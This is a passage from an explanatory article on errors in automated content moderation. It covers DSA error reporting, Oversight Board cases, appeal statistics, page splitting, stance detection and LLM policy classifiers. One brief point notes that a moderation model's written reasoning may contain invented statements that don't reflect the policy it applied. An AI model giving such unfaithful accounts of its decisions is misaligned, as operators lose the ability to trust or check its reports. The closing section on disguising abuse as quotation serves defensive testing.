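The EU's Digital Services Act should supply some of the missing figures. It requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break their accuracy figures down by official EU language. Those breakdowns could help test the complaint that systems do worse in languages other than English.

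But the article that creates this duty doesn't define an error. One company might have people recheck a random sample of automated removals, while another might count only the removals it later reversed. Suppose both remove 100,000 posts and 9,000 of those removals are wrong. The first company would report an error rate of about 9%. If the second reversed 2,000 removals on appeal, it could report 2%. A reader comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the second company's system was much more accurate.

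A figure for each language also combines every kind of post. The German figure, for example, averages sarcasm with spam, which is far easier to judge.

### Two rulings on quoted words

The Oversight Board's decisions supply what the averages lack, which is a full account of how one post came to be removed.

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt was about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The artist had called it "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", echoing a slogan of the people who ran such schools, and explained in the post that the purpose was to raise awareness. Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech, and a reviewer removed it. The artist appealed, but a second reviewer also decided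 that it broke the rules. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Oversight Board picked the case.

The first three words of the title, read alone, are a call to murder. The rest of the post makes the artist's meaning plain, but the two reviewers still misjudged it. The Board called the post a clear example of counterspeech. It asked Meta to assess how accurately its reviewers apply the exceptions for art and for speech that condemns abuse or raises awareness of it. Meta's general precision figures don't include that breakdown.

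In the Nazi quote case, decided in January 2021, the failure came instead from how Facebook applied its rule on dangerous individuals. It treated a quotation from such a person as support unless the user made another intention explicit. Facebook removed a user's post containing a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect and treating truth as unimportant. The user had meant it as a comparison with Donald Trump's presidency.

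Under that rule, a classifier that flagged every unexplained Goebbels quotation would have been working correctly, so the fault was in the rule. The Board overturned the removal, partly on the evidence of comments showing that the user's friends had understood the comparison. Although comments may have caused innocent articles on Naked Capitalism to be flagged, a moderator who ignored them here, to avoid blaming the user for other people's words, would have lost context that helped clear the post.

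Two rulings can't establish how often such mistakes happen, because the Board chooses very few cases and looks for ones that raise difficult questions. Meta has answered 326 of the Board's recommendations, and for 80% of them it has committed either to implementing the recommendation or to "exploring the feasibility" of doing so. Those commitments are very different, so the combined figure makes Meta's response hard to judge.

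On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced research on the use of language models in moderation, which should lead to guidance for the whole industry (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). One submission, from the campaign group CyberWell (2026), raises the interpretation of context as a persistent problem and complains about uneven enforcement against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. Guidance that satisfied both concerns would need to reduce wrong removals without giving repeat offenders an easy excuse.

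### Why reversals are a poor measure of error

Successful appeals don't reliably show how often a moderation system errs, because the people who complain are not a random sample of the people affected, and the reviewers who decide their complaints can be wrong too. For example, Google reversed more than half of the EU complaints about YouTube that it decided in the first half of 2025, but that share is not an error rate for all of YouTube's moderation decisions.

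These two problems can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, a platform removes 1,000 ordinary posts and 1,000 posts that quote abuse. For simplicity, reviewers correctly reject every appeal against a justified removal.

| | Ordinary posts | Posts that quote abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong removals | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 50 | 80 |
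| Appeals against justified removals | 50 | 20 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 20 |
| Success rate of appeals | 40% | 20% |

The system is four times as likely to be wrong when it removes a quotation, but appeals against those removals succeed half as often. A reader who saw only the appeal success rates in the last row would wrongly conclude that the system handled quotations better.

The example assumes that people who quote abuse appeal less often, which may not be true. Some would give up after losing an earlier appeal, and others would edit the post and try again. Nobody can appeal a decision they don't know about. An insider told the Financial Times that Meta's models also hide harmless posts without removing them, and a writer whose post reaches fewer people may think readers weren't interested.

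The low success rate in the second column comes from reviewers making the same mistake as the system. The wampum belt is a documented case, and the neighbourhood posts about racism suggest that this can happen fairly regularly. Reviewers are even more likely to agree with the system if they see its decision before reading the post.

Some reversals do not indicate a system error. A reviewer may accept "it was a joke" from a user who was serious, or the company may have relaxed its rule since the removal. Missed abuse hardly appears in these figures, because users have no reason to appeal when their abusive posts stay up.

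Appeals are still useful for finding and correcting individual mistakes. To estimate an error rate, a company would do better to give reviewers a random sample of posts, including ones its system left alone, and show them the thread but not the system's decision. It would also have to search for extra quotations and jokes. If one post in 500 quotes abuse, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 20 such posts, and misjudging one would move the error rate for that group by five percentage points.

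## Trials of remedies

Proposed remedies for these errors include splitting up web pages and rewriting a moderator's instructions. Researchers have tested many of the individual steps, but often on shop reviews, forums or training data for language models, so the results apply only partly to a newspaper's comment section.

### Splitting the page

A system can avoid page-level scoring by treating each part of a page as the work of whoever wrote it. That takes five steps:

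1. Use the structure of the page's code to separate the article from the comments.
2. Record each comment's author and the message it answers.
3. Mark the quoted words in every part, along with their source and whether the writer endorses, rejects or only reports them.
4. Score each part separately, supplying the message it answers as background.
5. Penalise only the part that breaks the rules.

Suppose the local paper bans "turnip-brain" as a slur and publishes an editorial about Councillor Hale. The readers and scores are fictional.

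| Part | Text | What the system records | Score alone | Score with the record | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editorial | "Councillor Hale called cyclists 'turnip-brains'. No councillor should talk like that." | Written by the paper; quotes Hale and rejects the slur | 0.84 | 0.10 | Keeps its advertising |
| Marta's comment | "Turnip-brains, every one of us. I cycled to my physics exam and had to ask a carrot the way." | Written by a reader; answers the editorial; repeats the slur to mock it | 0.88 | 0.25 | Stays up |
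| Dov's comment | "Typical turnip-brain. Stay off our roads." | Written by a reader; answers Marta; uses the slur against her | 0.90 | 0.93 | Comes down |

Under the highest-score rule with a threshold of 0.8, any one of the three texts would get the whole page flagged, so the paper couldn't regain its advertising by deleting Dov's comment alone. After the split, only Dov's comment scores above the threshold.

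Separating the parts means the paper loses a comment to each mistake instead of the income from an article, though it doesn't by itself make the classifier more accurate.

The extra scoring can require a lot of computation. If a language model receives the 6,000-character cycle-lane article again with each of its 200 comments, it has to process about 1.25 million characters instead of 46,000. It would process far fewer if the article were sent only with comments that reply to it directly, and every other comment were sent with its parent comment instead.

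### How well programs find the comments

*No comments* (Cafiero, Guille-Escuret and Ward, 2021) measured how much readers' comments can distort the picture of a website. The study collected 254 French-language sites that criticised at least one officially recommended vaccine. Some were radical sites, which opposed vaccination in general, and others were reformist sites, which objected only to certain vaccines. On reformist sites that also covered other subjects, 44 of the 113 links to radical sites were in the comments. An analysis of whole pages, comments included, would have overestimated how closely the owners of these sites associated with the radicals.

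Comments also changed the apparent subject of a doctor's blog. With comments included, a program that looks for recurring topics listed the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines among the blog's main themes. With comments removed, it replaced those two with the 2009 swine flu vaccine and the role of doctors in giving vaccinations, both of which the blogger cared about more.

Cafiero and colleagues inspected each site's code to find the patterns that mark where comments begin and end. A program then cut out either the whole comment section or each comment, with its author, date and position in the thread. Someone has to repeat the inspection for every new site design. The program also misses comments that load from Facebook or appear only when a reader clicks to see more. A moderation system would leave those comments unchecked, though the gap doesn't matter to a researcher who wants only the article.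 The paper gives no accuracy figure for the method.

Alarte, Galindo and colleagues (2024), in *DOM-Based Online Store Comments Extraction*, automated the search for reviews on a shop's page. Reviews usually share the same structure, so their program looks for groups of elements with the same size, depth and number of parts. It discards small groups and finds the section of the page that contains each remaining group. It then chooses the section that best combines a high word count, many kinds of repeated element, a deep position in the code and few images. The average F1 was 90.4%, and the program made no mistakes on most pages.

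News pages could be harder. An article's paragraphs also repeat the same structure, and a long article may contain more words than the comments beneath it, so the program could mistake the article for the comment section. Profile pictures would make this mistake more likely, because the formula divides by the number of images. In the setting that worked best in training, the program also discarded groups of three or fewer, so it could overlook a section with only a few comments.

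Forum tools such as *Harvest* (2021) extract each post's author, date and place in the sequence. A moderation system would need these details to match replies with the messages they answer. Harvest's developers built a test collection from 52 forums.

Accuracy also depends on the language. Bournonville and colleagues found that the extractor Readability had an average F1 of 0.96 on Greek news pages but only 0.67 on Chinese ones. The program uses cues that differ between languages, such as the number of commas. A company that tested its page splitter only in English could therefore penalise Chinese publishers for text that the splitter had put in the wrong place.

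Extraction takes little computing time with simple programs. Foley reports that most extractors based on hand-written rules took less than a tenth of a second per page on an ordinary computer. At a tenth of a second each, a million pages would take about 28 hours. The slower of the two neural systems took 10.4 seconds per page on a specialised processor, which is about 120 days for a million pages.

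A newspaper can avoid most of this work on its own site, because its comment software already stores who wrote each comment and which message it answers. An advertising network doesn't have these records. It could ask publishers to mark their comment sections in the code, then check samples itself to catch anyone who disguises an offensive article as a comment, but this arrangement is untested.

### How well programs judge a writer's stance

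Finding quotation marks is easy, but a system also has to determine what the writer thinks of the quoted words. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) comes closest to measuring this for moderation. It had GPT-4.1 rate texts for features such as approval of harm and neutral reporting, then used a formula to convert the ratings into a verdict on whether the author had harmful intent. Quoting, criticising or reporting harmful words was not supposed to count as harmful intent.

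Five people with research experience in language processing judged 200 of the texts. The method's verdict on intent matched the majority's for 84% of them. Pairs of judges agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the other 16% may be texts that reasonable readers interpret differently. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so the method might do better on an ordinary comment section. The 84% figure covers every kind of intent, so it doesn't show how accurately the method handles quotations.

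Mistakes in separate steps add up. If a program separated the comments correctly on 90% of pages and judged stance correctly for 84% of texts, and the mistakes were independent, both steps would succeed only about 76% of the time. The classifier would still have to make good use of the message being answered, and using that message produced only modest gains in earlier experiments.

### Lessons from filtering training data

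Companies that train language models face a similar choice between dropping a whole web page that contains something toxic and dropping only the toxic passage. The abusive comment on the 46,000-character cycle-lane page makes up 0.4% of the text, so dropping the whole page would also discard the other 99.6%.

Counting a document as toxic if any sentence in it is toxic can greatly increase the number of flagged documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a classifier with this rule on C4, a collection of web text, and flagged 5.75% of the documents, although C4's makers had already removed pages containing words on a list. A different word list flagged only 0.01%. The classifier may have caught abuse that the lists missed, but wrongly labeling a single sentence toxic was also enough to flag a whole document.

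*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese text collection whose makers filtered whole documents. They moved documents with a toxicity score above 3, roughly 1% of the text, into a separate set and published it for research, so other people can examine the filter's mistakes.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes a collection of about three trillion tokens, deleted single sentences instead. It trained classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, depending on the filter, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Language models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but *Dolma* used 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left too little text.

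They also compared three ways of preparing Reddit discussions. Treating every post and comment as a separate document produced better language models than joining comments into conversations or combining whole threads. They suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined texts caused the worse results. This mildly supports splitting pages, though they measured general language ability, not moderation.

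Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. They tried to train models that knew little about medicine but still understood related subjects such as biology. For the same loss of medical ability, models lost less biology with token filtering. Token filtering also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. For the largest models, document filtering multiplied the computing needed to learn medical text by about 30, and the strictest token filter multiplied it by more than 7,000.

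This is the best evidence that fine filtering can remove unwanted text with less damage to the rest. But whether an insult is acceptable depends on what the writer is doing with it, whereas "insulin" is a medical word whoever uses it. A filter that handles words one at a time could therefore be excellent at finding medical text and still delete every quoted slur.

Deleting the quotation also damages the text around it. Without its first sentence, all that remains of the editorial about Hale is "No councillor should talk like that", and a model can't learn what the paper was condemning. Rathi and Radford tested a method that avoids such gaps by giving the model the unwanted words as context without rewarding it for predicting them. Their medical experiment doesn't show whether this would help a model learn to recognise quoted abuse.

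Even narrow filters can affect some people more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on text that mentioned named people. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Perspective removed only 0.11% to 0.13% for every group. Two filters that dropped documents for being unlike Wikipedia or popular Reddit links removed between 11% and 45%, and affected men more. Those two filters select for quality rather than harmlessness, so their higher removal rates don't show how much text would be lost by filtering whole documents for abuse.

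Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite research in which removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A company that filters discussions of abuse out of its training data could therefore end up with a worse LLM moderator.

### Giving a language model a written rule

Operators of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard send it a policy along with each piece of content to judge. The local paper's policy could be: "Flag comments that insult people. Do not flag a comment that repeats an insult to report, reject or mock it. If you cannot tell, answer 'unsure'." The paper would add the editorial and Marta's comment as background and tell the model to judge only Dov's reply.

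OpenAI developed the approach for an internal system called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. For some product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test with several policies at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the larger safeguard model scored 32.5%. A text counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy, so these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and mistakes were independent, 46% would mean that the model was right about 86%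 of the time on each.

The larger model had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.79 on two public test collections. None of these results separates quotations or jokes from other texts, so they don't show whether the model would follow the second sentence of the newspaper's policy.

A moderator can check the model's written reasoning for misunderstandings, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy. A sensible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model applied the rule.

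Zhang and colleagues cite two newer systems for adjustable moderation. CoPE (2025) is a small language model that labels content under different policies, and FlexGuard (2026) gives a continuous risk score so operators can adjust how strict it is.

### Whether models apply the rule they receive

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a model's verdict changes when the rule changes. They wrote three rules, one on offensive wording, one on the author's harmful intent, and one on practical instructions for causing harm. Four language models judged the same texts under each rule separately, and the researchers compared the answers with verdicts calculated from GPT-4.1's ratings.

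These are the results for Civil Comments, the collection of comments from news sites:

| Model | Correct, wording rule | Correct, intent rule | Harmful intent caught | Both correct when wording and intent require different verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 91% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 89% | 62% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 75% | 52% | 42% |

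Under the wording rule, most mistakes were wrong flags. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule allowed. Under the intent rule, Gemini and GPT were right about nine times in ten even though they missed most of the harmful comments, because such comments were rare.

The last column is the most relevant to quotation, because a comment that quotes a severe slur to condemn it may break a rule about wording but not one about intent. A model that ignored the rule and always gave the same verdict would score zero in that column. Three of the four models got both verdicts right about two thirds of the time or more.

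That doesn't necessarily mean the models could distinguish wording from intent. A model that flagged nearly everything under the wording rule and almost nothing under the intent rule would also score well in the last column. The results fit this explanation, since the models got both verdicts right for only 39% to 52% of comments when the two rules required the same answer.

The models did much worse at distinguishing intent from practical instructions. When the rules on intent and instructions required different verdicts on a news comment, the models got both right only 25% to 31% of the time. For example, Llama flagged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under the rule against instructions, although the question contains none.

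Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the reference verdicts. The written wording rule makes an exception for some quoted words, but the formula behind the reference verdict uses only a score for offensive vocabulary, so a model that correctly accepted a quoted slur could lose a point. This can't explain the many wrong flags. GPT-4.1's errors could explain part of the missed intent, because a few mislabelled comments make a large difference when harmful ones are rare.

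### How the definition changes the errors

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dragomir (2026), *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, two small language models classified all 3,728 HateCheck texts under seven definitions of hate speech. The prompt was otherwise the same. These are the results for four of the definitions:

| Definition | Llama 3: harmless texts flagged | Llama 3: hate missed | Llama 3: denouncements quoting hate accepted | Qwen 2.5: harmless texts flagged | Qwen 2.5: hate missed |
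| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic: abusive language about a protected group | 43% | 3% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Restrictive: the writer must endorse harm, exclusion or a negative judgement | 36% | 7% | 22% | 23% | 7% |
| Modelled on Reddit's policy | 32% | 6% | 34% | 28% | 3% |
| Modelled on Croatian criminal law | 47% | 2% | 11% | 21% | 18% |

The restrictive definition explicitly excludes references to hate speech and criticism of it. Llama still flagged 78% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. Qwen followed the exclusion better and accepted 47% of them. Qwen wrongly flagged 97 fewer harmless texts with this definition than with the basic one, but missed 50 more hateful texts.

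The definition modelled on Reddit's policy lowered both of Qwen's error rates compared with the basic one, so protecting harmless speech doesn't always mean missing more hate. Dragomir suggests that practical moderation guidance is easier for a model to apply than legal language. The Croatian definition supports this, because it made Llama flag more and Qwen flag less. A newspaper can't assume a policy that works with one model will work with another.

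Changing the definition also failed to correct many mistakes. Of the 173 denouncements that contained quotations, Llama misclassified 105 under every one of the seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 81. GPT-4 improved much more on real counterspeech when its prompt explained the use-mention distinction with examples, so instructions can achieve more than they did with the small models.

Dragomir used HateCheck's original labels throughout. The Croatian definition covers only public incitement to violence or hatred, so some of Qwen's "missed" insults may not have met it. The 18% therefore partly measures the difference between the two definitions. Any operator who tests a narrower policy without relabelling the test examples will likewise make the model look worse at finding abuse.

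### When human review pays for itself

A newspaper can let the system act on clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person. Whether that saves money depends on how often the system is wrong and how much better the person does.

In this invented example, a review costs £0.50, any wrong decision costs the paper £5, and reviewers get one decision in ten wrong. A reviewed flag therefore costs £0.50 plus an average of £0.50 for mistakes, or £1. An automatic decision costs £5 multiplied by the chance that the system is wrong, so review saves money only when that chance exceeds 20%.

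| Type of comment flagged | Flags | Wrong flags | Cost if automatic | Cost if reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain insults | 600 | 5% | £150 | £600 |
| Heated replies | 300 | 30% | £450 | £300 |
| Quotations and jokes | 100 | 60% | £300 | £100 |
| All | 1,000 | 18% | £900 | £1,000 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing. Reviewing only the heated replies, quotations and jokes costs £550 in total, which is less than either.

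The saving depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they misjudged 40% of quotations and jokes, perhaps because they couldn't see the thread, reviewing those 100 flags would cost £250 instead of £100. A missed threat could also cost far more than £5, which would give the paper reason to review even some plain insults, or comments the system had not flagged.

Choosing which flags to review is harder than it appears from the table. Perspective often gave high scores to quotations that condemned hate, so a newspaper that reviewed only scores near the threshold would miss many of them. It should also review flagged comments that contain quotation marks or phrases such as "he called them", or whose parent comment contains the same insult. It should review a few confident decisions at random as well, to find unexpected kinds of mistakes.

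York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them. For example, the tools could decide which posts need attention first, while people interpret the context. They also recommend regular checks for bias, particularly in languages with little training data. The recommendations draw on years of documented failures, but the post doesn't report a trial in which a platform adopted the recommendations and made fewer mistakes.

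More review can also harm moderators, which the table leaves out. In the first post of the same series, EFF concedes that automation can spare moderators from horrific material, which they often view for low pay and with great harm to their mental health. Sending people only the ambiguous quotations and jokes would preserve some of that benefit.

### Better notices, appeals and narrower penalties

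Naked Capitalism received a list of addresses and categories, so its editor had to guess the cause. A more useful notice for the invented page would read: "Dov's comment, 'Typical turnip-brain. Stay off our roads.', breaks the rule against insults. Advertisements beside the comments will return when you remove it. The editorial is not affected." With that notice, the paper could fix the problem in a minute or explain why Google had misunderstood.

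The Oversight Board suggests that newer AI models may be able to identify violations "on a more granular level". If a language model quotes the offending passage, the operator can easily check that it appears in the text, but checking that it caused the decision is much harder because the model's stated reasoning may be wrong.

More precise notices could help abusers find wording that gets past the system. But Dov already knows what he wrote, and the paper can't fix a violation it can't find. Publishing the classifier's exact scores would reveal more than quoting the comment does. People still disagree about whether detailed notices would reduce repeat mistakes or encourage evasion. A company could test this by sending them to a random half of publishers.

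Appeals let the writer supply missing context, such as the message a joke was answering. York and McSherry want human reviewers to decide appeals promptly, including appeals against human decisions. That only helps if the reviewer has enough context and time. In the wampum belt case, a second reviewer repeated the first one's mistake.

Google's *What to do if your content is flagged as potentially policy-violating* explains that the company may restrict advertising on risky material, particularly user comments, before deciding whether it breaks the rules. Publishers can vouch for the material by requesting a review. If several requests turn out to concern real violations, Google may limit the publisher's ability to make more.

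A limit on bad requests discourages publishers from appealing everything, but it also penalises a publisher who can't tell which comment Google objects to and honestly believes the page is acceptable. The limit would be fairer if Google named the passage first. Google could also keep paying for advertisements near the article while it checked the comments, so the publisher didn't bear the whole cost of the delay.

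Narrower penalties would probably be the easiest remedy for a misjudged comment, because they don't require a better classifier. Google already moved from penalising whole sites to single pages in 2017. Penalising only the comment section would go one step further, but some advertisers may not want to appear anywhere on a page with abuse. Google could offer them a stricter setting and keep other advertisers' ads beside the article. This is also only a proposal, and there is no public evidence of how many advertisers would accept it.

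### Abuse disguised as quotation or irony

Most of these remedies protect people who quote abuse or joke about it, so abusers have a reason to pretend they are doing the same. A commenter could present an insult as a quotation, or call it ironic when a moderator objects. People who spread hate have adapted to moderation before. An older report by the think tank New America describes white supremacists who replaced ethnic slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" to avoid detection.

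A rule that exempted everything in quotation marks would be easy to abuse. The newspaper could instead exempt a quotation only if the writer rejects it, mocks it or reports it for a clear purpose. Dov's quotation of Hale's insult would not qualify, because Dov praises it. The exemption should also cover only the quoted words, so a commenter who quotes one slur to condemn it and then adds another would still be responsible for the second.

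Some disguised abuse would pass even a careful check of whether the writer endorses the quoted words. "Hale called people like you turnip-brains" could be sympathy or a taunt, depending on who sends it and to whom. If one user posted it under every comment another wrote, a moderator could act on the repeated harassment without proving what the user meant by the quotation. For threats and the worst slurs, a site could require writers to paraphrase or blank out the words, whatever their purpose. That would inconvenience some honest critics, but it would make abuse much harder to excuse as quotation.

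Existing studies suggest the objection is serious. Gemini caught only a quarter of the harmful intent in news comments, and Qwen missed more hate under the restrictive definition. But neither experiment included people who disguised abuse to exploit an exemption.

The balance also depends on how many quotations are sincere. Suppose an exemption saves 80% of sincere quotations from removal but lets through 30% of the abuse disguised as quotation that the site would otherwise have removed. Among 900 sincere quotations and 100 disguised ones, it saves 720 acceptable comments and leaves up 30 abusive ones. If abusers learn the rule and the mix shifts to 100 sincere and 900 disguised, it saves 80 and leaves up 270.

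Before exempting quotations or jokes from moderation, an operator could test how easily people could exploit the exemption. Volunteers would read the rule and try to rewrite abusive comments so that the system accepts them, while other people wrote sincere quotations and jokes. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written each comment would then judge whether it was abusive. Repeating the test after the volunteers had seen the system's decisions would show how quickly they learned to exploit the exemption.
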